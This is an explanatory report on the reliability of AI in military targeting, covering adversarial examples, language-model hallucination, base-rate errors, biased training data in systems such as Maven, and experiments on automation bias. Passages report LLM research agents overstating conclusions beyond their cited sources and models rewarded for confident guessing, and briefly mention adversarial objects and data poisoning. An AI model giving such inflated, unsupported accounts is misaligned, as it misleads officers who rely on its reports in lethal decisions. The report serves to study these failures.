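Investigators can trace why Patriot's rule-based software took a certain action. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) contrasts such systems with trained models, whose learned rules are much harder to trace. Those rules may depend on features that no person would use.

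*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the best-known demonstration, a 3D-printed plastic turtle with small changes to its surface that made an image classifier label it a rifle. The researchers had picked "rifle" at random. The classifier gave that label from every viewpoint they sampled, yet it recognised an unaltered copy as a turtle nearly every time. Researchers call such objects adversarial examples. ARI mentions another, in which pieces of tape on a stop sign led software to read it as a speed limit sign.

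A reviewer with the photograph would catch this error at once, because the altered turtle still looks like a turtle to people, but a reviewer who sees only "rifle, 0.97" in a target list could not. She also couldn't predict from experience which other objects might fool the software, because they may not look alike to her. The military ethicist Shannon French, in *War and Technology*, argues that this makes machine errors harder to guard against than familiar human ones. A sergeant knows that a tired sentry may mistake a shovel for a rifle at dusk, and can plan for it.

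Misleading features also arise without an enemy. French recounts an experiment in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier on 20 photographs to distinguish wolves from huskies. They deliberately chose photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. On 60 new photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. If most new photographs of wolves also contained snow, its labels would be mostly right, and someone who checked only the labels could easily miss the fault.

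Since the turtle, robustness researchers have studied this kind of accidental failure more. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes much of the overconfidence to models' use of fine visual detail, such as texture, as a shortcut. This detail changes most when conditions change. Training a model partly on images with the fine detail filtered out improved its calibration. The results of Hekler and Lehmann and their colleagues suggest that progress is uneven, since some models perform well under blur and noise while others fail badly under cloud. Their tests provide little evidence about objects that an enemy has designed to deceive the software.

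### Fluent statements without a fact behind them

Language models can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation is statistical. In its first stage of training, a model learns to produce text like that in a huge collection. Spelling follows patterns, so the model learns it well, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from other text in the collection. Kalai and colleagues show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and they derive a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should give false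 answers about at least 20 per cent of birthdays after this stage. Intelligence reports contain many similar facts, such as grid references, serial numbers and the names of junior officers.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this because most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and declining to answer earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8 points (0.1 − 0.9), and declining would be the better choice. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right.

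Developers have made progress in getting models to decline questions instead of guessing, at least when the questions are short and about general knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong guesses but not refusals. For the test's current version, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists one Gemini 4 model with a hallucination rate of about 4 per cent, which is how often it answered wrongly when it should have declined. The most accurate model, a version of Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly.

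A staff officer is more likely to ask for a summary of documents than for a fact from the model's memory. Access to sources reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *HalluHard* (2026), a set of 950 difficult conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, Claude Opus 4.5 made unsupported claims in about 60 per cent of cases without web search and about 30 per cent with it. That model is now about a year old.

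The references in a summary can make it look better checked than it is. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined research reports by 14 language models. In the leading models' reports, more than 94 per cent of the links worked and more than 80 per cent led to a page on the right subject. The page supported the stated fact in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. An officer who clicks on a reference and sees a relevant page may not check whether it supports the stated fact.

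Summaries can also lose the disagreement between sources. Suppose one report describes tubes on a truck, a second repeats a social media post about launchers, and a third describes farmers moving irrigation equipment. A model might condense them to "several sources indicate launchers in the district". Each reference is genuine, but the reader can no longer tell that only one observer saw the truck, or that the third report contradicted this conclusion.

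*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing and measures it in seven systems on civilian research questions. In every system and every set of questions, at least 22 per cent of the main conclusions were materially stronger than the cited documents justified. For Gemini Deep Research, the worst of the seven, the figure was 85 to 93 per cent.

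Numbers are especially easy to separate from their sources. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which covers scientific papers written by AI, notes that the same value can refer to different quantities in different entries of a results file. The hard part of checking a claim is finding which entry it refers to. Similarly, "twelve vehicles" could come from any of three reports, each about a different road.

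### When most of the flags are wrong

Searching for combatants has the same problem as searching for rare launchers. Suppose 100,000 people live in an area, 2,000 of them are combatants, and a system correctly classifies 90 per cent of each group. It flags 1,800 combatants and 9,800 of the other 98,000. Of the 11,600 people flagged, only about 16 per cent are combatants.

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

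where *b* is the base rate (the share of combatants in the population, here 0.02), *s* is the share of combatants that the system flags (0.9) and *f* is the share of other people that it flags (0.1).

A test can easily hide this problem. If the engineers try the system on 2,000 combatants and 2,000 civilians, and it flags 1,800 of the first group and 200 of the second, they could truthfully report that 90 per cent of its flags are right. In the area itself, the same software with the same error rates would be right in only 16 per cent of its flags. To reach 90 per cent there, it would have to wrongly flag only one civilian in 490 instead of one in ten.

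A second, independent and equally accurate check of the 11,600 flagged people would leave 1,620 combatants correctly flagged and 980 other people wrongly flagged. The remaining flags would be right 62 per cent of the time.

People tend to neglect base rates even when they know them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of breast cancer screening. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80 per cent of cancers and clears 90 per cent of healthy women, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have the disease. Physicians often give a much higher figure, because they mistake the test's detection rate for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

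In the same paper, 46 online participants judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from software. They became better at telling when to follow the advice if the software had been trained on a balanced set of cases. When it had been trained on too many dengue cases, they didn't improve, and the software's bias and their own neglect of base rates reinforced each other. This small study of laypeople is only weak evidence about trained analysts, but it suggests that people don't automatically correct for a system that flags too much.

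### After the strike

A doctor who suspects cancer can order a biopsy to find out whether the screening test was right, but a strike may destroy the best evidence of what the target was. Suppose the analyst approves the attack on the pipe truck. The drone video shows a burning vehicle with metal tubes around it. The damage assessment confirms that the missile hit its target, and a clerk records one launcher destroyed. Nobody inspects the wreck because it is in enemy territory.

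The headquarters can build an impressive record this way. In the earlier example of 10,000 trucks, the classifier flagged 288, of which 90, fewer than a third, were launchers. If the force attacked all 288 and destroyed 274, it could still report a success rate of 95 per cent, because the rate measures whether the weapons hit what they were aimed at.

The analyst also learns little from the other outcomes. If she rejects a box, the truck drives away and she may never learn what it was carrying. If the software misses a launcher, there is no record of the error until the launcher fires or someone finds it. Survivors, journalists and aid workers may report a mistaken strike, but they can't reach every site, and the military may not believe them. The analyst therefore sees a long run of apparent successes and reasonably concludes that the software is reliable.

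Strikes wrongly recorded as successes can also end up in the software's training data. If engineers train on past strikes, the image of the truck full of pipes is labeled as a launcher, and the next version may classify a similar truck as a launcher with higher confidence.

Even a correct label can hide a mistake. French describes how Michael Campbell, a US Marine colonel in Somalia in 1992, had orders to destroy three enemy tanks beside a poor civilian community. As his unit approached, the turrets turned towards it, and his subordinates urgently asked to fire. He refused, and then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks during the night, and the children had been playing in them. Software that labelled the objects as tanks would have been right. If Campbell had fired, a damage assessment from the air could have recorded three destroyed tanks and nothing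 else.

### How far explanations help

If a reviewer could see why the software chose a label, she might spot a bad reason even when the answer looked plausible. The husky experiment supports this. Its classifier called animals wolves because of snow, an obviously bad reason. Ribeiro and his colleagues showed the results to graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. According to French, far too many trusted the classifier until they saw an explanation of the patterns it relied on.

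The pipe truck error is harder to catch. One common kind of explanation, a heat map, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the label. On the truck, it would probably highlight the rack of tubes, where a human expert would look for a launcher. The explanation would be accurate, but it would make the analyst more confident in a wrong label. Heat maps help reviewers catch labels based on snow because people can see that snow is irrelevant. They help much less when the feature that led to the wrong label also looks convincing to the reviewer.

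Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, has given engineers some better clues. Lehmann and colleagues compared how 15 of their models represented clear and damaged images internally. In the models trained on satellite and aerial pictures, the representation and the confidence both changed less when the image got worse. These models also made confident errors on about 14 per cent of badly distorted images, compared with 6 per cent for models trained on ordinary photographs. The team treats the link as a hypothesis because its evidence is only correlational. An engineer could use such a measurement to reject a model before deployment, but it wouldn't help an analyst with 72 seconds to decide whether a particular truck is a launcher.

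A language model's uncertainty could also help a reviewer find errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers. A platform could show the model's uncertainty beside each sentence of a summary. This would help most where uncertainty is high. It would help less if the model had repeated a false report with low uncertainty, because the error would then lie in the source.

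Evidence against a label may be more useful to a reviewer than reasons for it. To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues used one program to collect passages that supported a claim and another to search the same documents for passages that limited or contradicted it. They designed the method to grade finished reports, but a targeting platform could show both lists to the analyst. For the pipe truck, the second list might include the report about farmers moving irrigation equipment, and she could weigh it without knowing how the classifier works.

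## How do biased training data cause failures that people miss?

Training data are biased when they differ in some consistent way from the people, places and objects that a system will encounter in use. The software's errors then follow a pattern. For example, software trained without pictures of pipe trucks will probably label most of them as launchers, whereas if it had mislabeled one pipe truck through a random error, it would probably label the next one correctly.

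Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), separate two meanings of "bias". In the neutral sense, a system is biased if it works better in some conditions than in others, as a self-driving car trained on London data works better in London. In the other sense, a system is biased if it treats a group of people unfairly. States usually mean unfairness when they raise bias in talks on autonomous weapons, though Blanchard and Bruun, citing the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), say states rarely discuss it in depth. The same gap in the data can cause both kinds of bias, since software trained on few pictures of towns will work poorly in towns and therefore treat the people who live there unfairly.

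### Pictures from the last war

A driverless car company can get more pictures of pedestrians by sending its cars out again. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get. Armed forces may have a lot of one kind of imagery, such as overhead drone video, and very little of any other kind, because earlier fighting didn't require the rest.

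Maven's founders were worried about a future war with China, but the first training data came from Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia, where US drones were flying. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that the team also had access to several years of older footage stored in cupboards, but couldn't make it work with current systems.

Engineers often have to train models on stand-ins for real targets. Before a US Army exercise called Ivy Sting, a team spent a week teaching its models to recognise "hulks", the old vehicles that soldiers shoot at on a firing range, according to ExecutiveGov. That may have been sensible for an exercise on the same range, but a model trained on hulks may miss a working tank under a net, because a hulk has no crew or warm engine and nobody has tried to hide it. Engineers can also generate artificial images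 from real ones to add new angles and weather, but only for objects they already know about.

Even a large training dataset can contain very few examples of what matters. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, describe class-imbalance bias, in which a model recognises a category less reliably when the training data contain fewer examples of it. Engineers know about this problem and can add artificial examples of the rare category, but they have to know which category is underrepresented.

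### An average that hides the towns

Suppose that 95 per cent of a classifier's training images show open ground and 5 per cent show towns. It learns to label 96 per cent of the open-ground images correctly, but only 60 per cent of the town images. The engineers test it on images they held back from the same collection, which therefore have the same mix. The overall accuracy is

(0.95 × 0.96) + (0.05 × 0.60) = 0.942

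The engineers truthfully report 94 per cent. The army then sends the software to a district where 80 per cent of the scenes are towns, and the accuracy becomes

(0.20 × 0.96) + (0.80 × 0.60) = 0.672

The software handles each kind of scene as well as it did before, but the mix of scenes has changed. The test could not reveal the problem because its mix was as lopsided as the training data's.

Training can also widen the gap in accuracy between open ground and towns. Engineers usually adjust a model to reduce its average error, and town images make up only a twentieth of that average. They may therefore reject a classifier that is much better in towns but slightly worse on open ground, because its average error could be higher.

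| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on open ground | 96% | 93% |
| Accuracy in towns | 60% | 85% |
| Test result, with 5% towns | 94% | 93% |
| Result in the district, with 80% towns | 67% | 87% |

An engineer who picks the classifier with the higher test score will pick A, which will then make more than twice as many errors in the district.

Scoring the towns separately would help, but a precise score requires enough town images. In a test of 1,000 images, only 50 show towns, and the classifier gets 30 of them right, so its true accuracy in towns could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent. To measure it to within three percentage points, the engineers would need about 1,000 town images. Getting that many from the old collection would mean labelling 20,000 images.

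They would also have to suspect that towns were different. Most people would, but fewer would see farmers carrying pipes on racks as a reason to score farm districts separately.

### Maven in the snow

Maven's accuracy has dropped in this way several times. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after Maven's first combat trials in the Middle East, its algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy. Manson told The Wire China that when the US military later used Maven's algorithms in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower.

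In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so analysts could not use them to assess damage.

The most widely repeated figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg article. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the article, adds that the human figure came from analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts.

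These numbers are evidence that desert data caused the failures, but they don't prove it. Snow also makes tanks harder for people to see, so a fair test would compare Maven with soldiers looking at the same snowy images. The 80 and 60 per cent figures also come from different kinds of images and different tasks, so they don't show that Maven got worse over time.

The US military then collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and asked its contractors to retrain the algorithms. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes officers calling technology companies for improvements overnight. Detection scores began to recover, which is better evidence that the data were at fault. Manson told The Wire China that the recovery took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war. The new images were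 also biased, since tanks lined up on a road are much easier to recognise than tanks in a wood.

The military has since tried to collect the data before it needs them. In 2023 it began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and in 2025 it showed General Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want. On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can make the algorithm lose track of a ship.

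### Confidently wrong

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program. It had performed well when the sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right about 25 per cent of the time in this test, but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

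A reviewer who trusted those scores would have expected one answer in ten to be wrong, but about three in four were. However, the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the failure. It is also only one test of one program, although the newer models that Lehmann and colleagues tested also gave wrong answers with high confidence under heavy simulated cloud. A 2026 retelling in Military Times described the 25 per cent as accuracy in "real conditions", but the original article describes a test.

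### Wrong labels pass the test

People have to label what each training image shows. The Maven team first asked volunteers from the armed services, but their labels were poor and inconsistent, and some volunteers got so fed up that they scrawled swear words on the images. The team then tried several companies, with mixed success. According to Manson, the US agency that now oversees part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

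Careless mistakes are fairly easy to find because two people who label the same image will often disagree, but a mistake that all the labellers share is much harder to find. Suppose they label every truck that carries a rack of tubes as a launcher. If the test set has 1,000 trucks, of which 100 are launchers, 50 carry racks of pipes and 850 have no rack, they will label 150 trucks as launchers.

Suppose labellers have marked some trucks carrying pipes as launchers. A classifier that has learned their mistake agrees with every label and scores 100 per cent, although a third of the trucks it calls launchers are carrying pipes. A better classifier, which recognises the pipes, disagrees with 50 labels and scores only 95 per cent, so the engineers would probably reject it.

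More test images would not help if the same people labelled them by the same rule. A test measures agreement with its labels, so it can't show that the labels are wrong. The engineers would need independent evidence, such as a report from someone who had looked inside the trucks.

Prejudice can enter the labels in the same way. Bode and Bhila give the example of a counter-terrorism system built on the assumption that any devout Muslim is an extremist. If the people who label the data share this assumption, the model will learn to treat signs of devotion as signs of danger, and the test will count all of these judgements as correct. An enemy could also add false examples on purpose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this data poisoning and warn that the damage is hard to detect afterwards.

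### Phones that stand for fighters

A camera can't show whether a person without a uniform belongs to an armed group, so designers use a proxy, something measurable that is supposed to indicate membership. The best-known system with this problem is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups.

SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of prepaid phone cards. Members of an armed group may prefer them, but so may civilians in some communities. Suppose 5 per cent of settled residents and 80 per cent of migrant workers use them. A program that treated the cards as a sign of membership would then suspect an innocent migrant worker 16 times as often as an innocent settled resident.

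A real system would probably combine the phone with other signs. This helps if the other signs are independent, but they may not be, since migrant workers may also change addresses often and travel in groups. Removing ethnicity or nationality from the data may not help either, because a model can rely on dialect, address or phone use instead. SIPRI warns that models can learn such connections without their designers intending it.

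Proxies can also cause a program to undercount civilians. If it uses the number of active phones to estimate how many civilians are near a target, it will miss people who have no phone. In a building with 60 people and 20 active phones, a program that assumed one phone per person would report 20 people. A commander who relied on that number could approve a strike that he would have rejected if he had known about the other 40.

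### A school in the wrong database

On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to a preliminary military investigation, officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The building had once been part of the military base next door.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored,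 for the sake of "expediency", repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the platform that staff used to develop targets.

AI's part in the mistake is less clear. Kalinin (2026), in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that lists Maven among the tools the Pentagon used, along with old data and satellite images. The other accounts trace the error to a database entry rather than a trained model, and officers without AI could have made the same mistake from that entry.

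AI can make an outdated record more dangerous, because the error may reappear in every product that uses the record. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. If the map draws on a database that lists a school as a military building, the school gets no blue outline. An analyst who checks the map before approving a strike on the building will then wrongly conclude that she has confirmed the target.

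Some targeting experts hope that software could automatically check public services such as Google Maps and flag buildings whose use has changed, so that a person could look at them again.

Training data also go out of date, which SIPRI calls data drift. A model trained before a war, when a road was empty at night, may treat night traffic as suspicious when families start using the road to flee. As the war goes on, the old pattern becomes a worse guide to who is on the road.

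### Past strikes as new training data

When a force retrains its software on data from its own operations, the software can learn to repeat earlier mistakes, such as a clerk's record of a truck carrying pipes as a destroyed launcher. The force's choice of where to look can have the same effect, even if every record is correct.

Suppose two districts contain equal numbers of fighters, and each drone flight finds one. In the first month, commanders happen to send 60 flights to the eastern district and 40 to the western one, so they record 60 fighters in the east and 40 in the west. If software then assigns flights in proportion to past finds, the split will stay at 60 to 40, and commanders will never learn from the records that the districts are alike. If commanders instead send 80 flights to the district with more finds and 20 to the other, the east will look four times as dangerous as the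 west in the next month's records.

Bode and Bhila describe a similar loop in systems that flag people. If a system repeatedly flags people of one sex and appearance from one neighbourhood, and nobody corrects it, it eventually classifies everyone who fits that description as a threat. They think the danger is greater in systems designed to produce more targets, because these start from a few suspects and keep connecting them to other people.

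Reviewers can also add bias to the feedback loop, because a system that learns from the recommendations analysts accept will adopt their preferences, including their prejudices. If an analyst tends to approve boxes drawn around young men, the system will gradually show that analyst more of them.

### Who counts as a combatant

Both people and software may misjudge men of fighting age. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on drone warfare, including Sarah Shoker's book on military-age males, about the practice of assuming that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. If a force records all such men as combatants after a strike and later trains a model on those records, the model will learn to treat a man's age and location as evidence that he is a combatant. Testing the model on the same records won't reveal the error because they contain the same assumption.

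Ordinary behaviour can add to the error. SIPRI mentions men who carry rifles to hunt or fire them at celebrations. A system that has learned to associate groups of armed young men with the enemy may flag all of these men.

A system trained only on images of male fighters may fail to recognise a female fighter. SIPRI treats this as a military problem rather than a humanitarian one. Female civilians may be in more danger from software that estimates a weapon's effects. If its designers used the male body as the standard, its estimates may be wrong for women and children.

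Ethnic bias in a model may come from unbalanced training images. SIPRI suggests that if the internet has more images of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, a model trained on those images may be more likely to label black people as threats. Models may also fail to recognise darker-skinned people as civilians, or to detect them at all. The same group can therefore be wrongly flagged when software identifies enemies and missed when it counts civilians.

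People with disabilities may be missing from the training data. A model trained without images of wheelchairs may not detect a person who uses one. A system designed to detect hostile behaviour may mistake someone for a threat because he shouts, or because he can't hear a warning and doesn't respond. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a war. In a town of 10,000, a model that relied on the peacetime share could undercount them by as many as 1,400.

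Failing to recognise surrender is especially serious because the law forbids attacks on people who are giving up. SIPRI's researchers asked experts to consider an imaginary loitering munition that would not attack when it detected arms raised above the head. Several experts objected that signals of surrender vary between cultures. A wounded person may also be unable to raise their arms. Surrenders are rare compared with other battlefield events, so engineers have few examples to train a model to recognise other ways of surrendering.

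Most of these cases are hypothetical. SIPRI drew on published research, five interviews and a workshop with 15 experts, and did not measure the error rates of weapons in use. This kind of bias is real in civilian systems, where researchers have repeatedly found that image software misidentifies darker-skinned people more often. There is much less public evidence about the size of the bias in military systems, partly because armed forces seldom disclose their training data.

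### Why reviewers don't see the pattern

A reviewer may share the assumption that caused the error. If software flags a group of armed men in a village as a threat, an analyst who doesn't know about the local hunting season will see one too. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that operators more readily accept an output that fits what they already expect. The matching output may then make the analyst more certain, even though both judgements depend on the same mistaken assumption.

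She also sees only what the software shows her. Suppose a town contains 50 launchers, and the software flags 30 of them along with 10 harmless trucks. A perfect reviewer would reject the 10 trucks and approve the 30 launchers. She could then calculate the precision, which is the share of flags that were right:

30 / (30 + 10) = 75 per cent

She could not calculate the recall, which is the share of launchers that the software found:

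30 / (30 + 20) = 60 per cent

The 20 missed launchers never appear in her queue, so she can't count them, no matter how carefully she works. To find them, someone would have to search the images the software left unmarked.

Reviewers can also miss civilians whom the software failed to detect. If the platform reports four people near a target, a careful analyst can check that all four are there. But if the software missed a fifth person, she has nothing to check, and the attack looks safer than it is. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, warn that such omissions expose the people concerned to greater harm. With a false alarm, the reviewer at least has an image to question.

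Even a reviewer who sees the errors may not recognise a pattern in them. Suppose that at each of 20 headquarters, the software wrongly flags one prepaid phone user a day, so each analyst sees a single mistake. Someone who compared all 20 cases might notice that everyone flagged was a migrant worker, but only if the headquarters recorded that detail and shared it.

Bode and Bhila cite research that found people may also pick up a system's bias and keep it after they stop using the system. Analysts could therefore keep making a faulty program's mistakes after the army switched it off.

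Training might help. SIPRI recommends teaching military staff which situations are most prone to bias, but leaves open whether this asks too much of people who have to work fast. Another approach is to use AI only for narrow tasks whose results people can predict fairly well. General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-network programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can then second-guess the software. This works best for tasks the operators know well, but they are less likely to notice a mistaken assumption built into the software if they share it.

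### People are biased too

Bruun and Bo acknowledge that soldiers and intelligence officers had prejudices long before militaries used AI. Defenders of the software can add that a model's bias is easier to measure than a person's. Engineers can give a classifier two versions of a street scene, one with a man standing and one with him using a wheelchair, compare the results, and repeat the test with thousands of scenes. An officer who took the same test would soon guess its purpose and might answer more carefully than he would at work.

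A model's bias may also be easier to correct than human habits. After the failures in Ukraine, contractors retrained Maven's algorithms and could replace the old version everywhere. Changing the habits of thousands of analysts would take much longer. People also have blind spots. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson recounts how an early Maven algorithm in Somalia spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. Analysts had earlier stopped using the software because its labels flickered on and off and it marked everything in view.

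Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, responds to the comparison between AI and people in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025) by arguing that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. This is plausible, because one model can affect every headquarters that uses it, while 20 analysts with different prejudices will sometimes correct each other. But if a model were less biased than the analysts, its wide use would spread that improvement.

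Bias can be measured, but testers need enough images of each group, labels that they have checked against independent evidence, and a comparable score for people. The Maven team struggled to judge its early algorithms because it had no human baseline. Buyers may also lack access to the training data. Some government officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without that access, but companies often treat their data as trade secrets, and many military systems build on general models that private firms have trained.

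Better data can also harm the people they are supposed to protect, because records that help a model recognise civilians could help it track them. An army has to collect information about a district's minorities, family structures and dialects to represent them in the data, and SIPRI's experts warned that this could mean more surveillance.

The case for using the model is strongest when testers have compared it with human analysts on the same recent, local images and scored each group separately. Without such a test, a commander has no good reason to assume that the model is less biased than the staff. Its mistakes will also affect more decisions than any one officer's would.

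## Do soldiers trust machine advice too much or too little?

Even a classifier that has done well in a fair comparison with human analysts will sometimes be wrong, and the result then depends on whether the analyst accepts its label. Experiments with military participants have mostly found that they tend to ignore the machine's advice or prefer a person's. Many critics expect the opposite, that analysts will approve the machine's labels without much thought. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported such warnings from a hearing in Washington in September 2026. The experiments, however, were not much like war. They were short, participants usually knew when advice came from AI, and in some of them the adviser was wrong half the time.

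### Friend or enemy?

The largest experiment used civilians. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants told the aircraft apart by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more images, with either seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features partly or wholly hidden.

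After most answers, participants received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then keep their answer or switch. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and their first answer was final. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and they chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They followed human advisers more often than AI advisers when the advisers were well tested, but followed AI advisers more often when the advisers were still in testing.

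How readily participants switched to the AI's answer also depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent at a low score on the index, though one close to the average participant's, and fell to 16 per cent for people with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

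A switch can correct a mistake or introduce one, and both count the same, so the peak shows more reliance on AI but not necessarily too much. Better evidence comes from the participants who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. People who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing when to follow it.

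Most participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in untimed practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing does no worse by taking advice. People who got every practice image right later switched to the AI's answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched their answers about half as often as the civilians. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians largely ignored how well the adviser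 had been tested.

To count errors, the researchers used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates in the second and last rows differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 per cent is 20 errors divided by all 516 trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make an error by following it. The adjusted rates come from a separate analysis of 870 trials, from both groups together, in which the AI was wrong. About half the advice was wrong, so leaving out the correct advice roughly doubles the rate:

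20 / (516 / 2) = 7.8 per cent

The published figure of 8.3 per cent differs slightly because it also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. It is the better measure of how often cadets give in to bad advice, but it is based on very few errors, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. The civilians' interval, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent, doesn't overlap with it.

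The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret because the table probably includes many trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, although the paper describes them as trials in which it contradicted the participant's first answer. The cadets completed 1,180 easy rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of all their rounds, which would give about 519 easy rounds with advice. The 516 trials look like nearly all of these, yet random advice on a choice between two answers should contradict the first answer only about half the time.

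If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the 45 per cent would greatly overstate algorithm aversion. The rates for following wrong advice would be too low, because people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice could not switch to it. The gap between cadets and civilians would probably remain, since the cadets were better at the task and so started with more correct answers that wrong advice could change. Even without this problem, people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

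The researchers think military education may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but they did not test this. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice images right and the civilians 52 per cent, although adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap in error rates. The civilians also came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were more sceptical of AI to begin with. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

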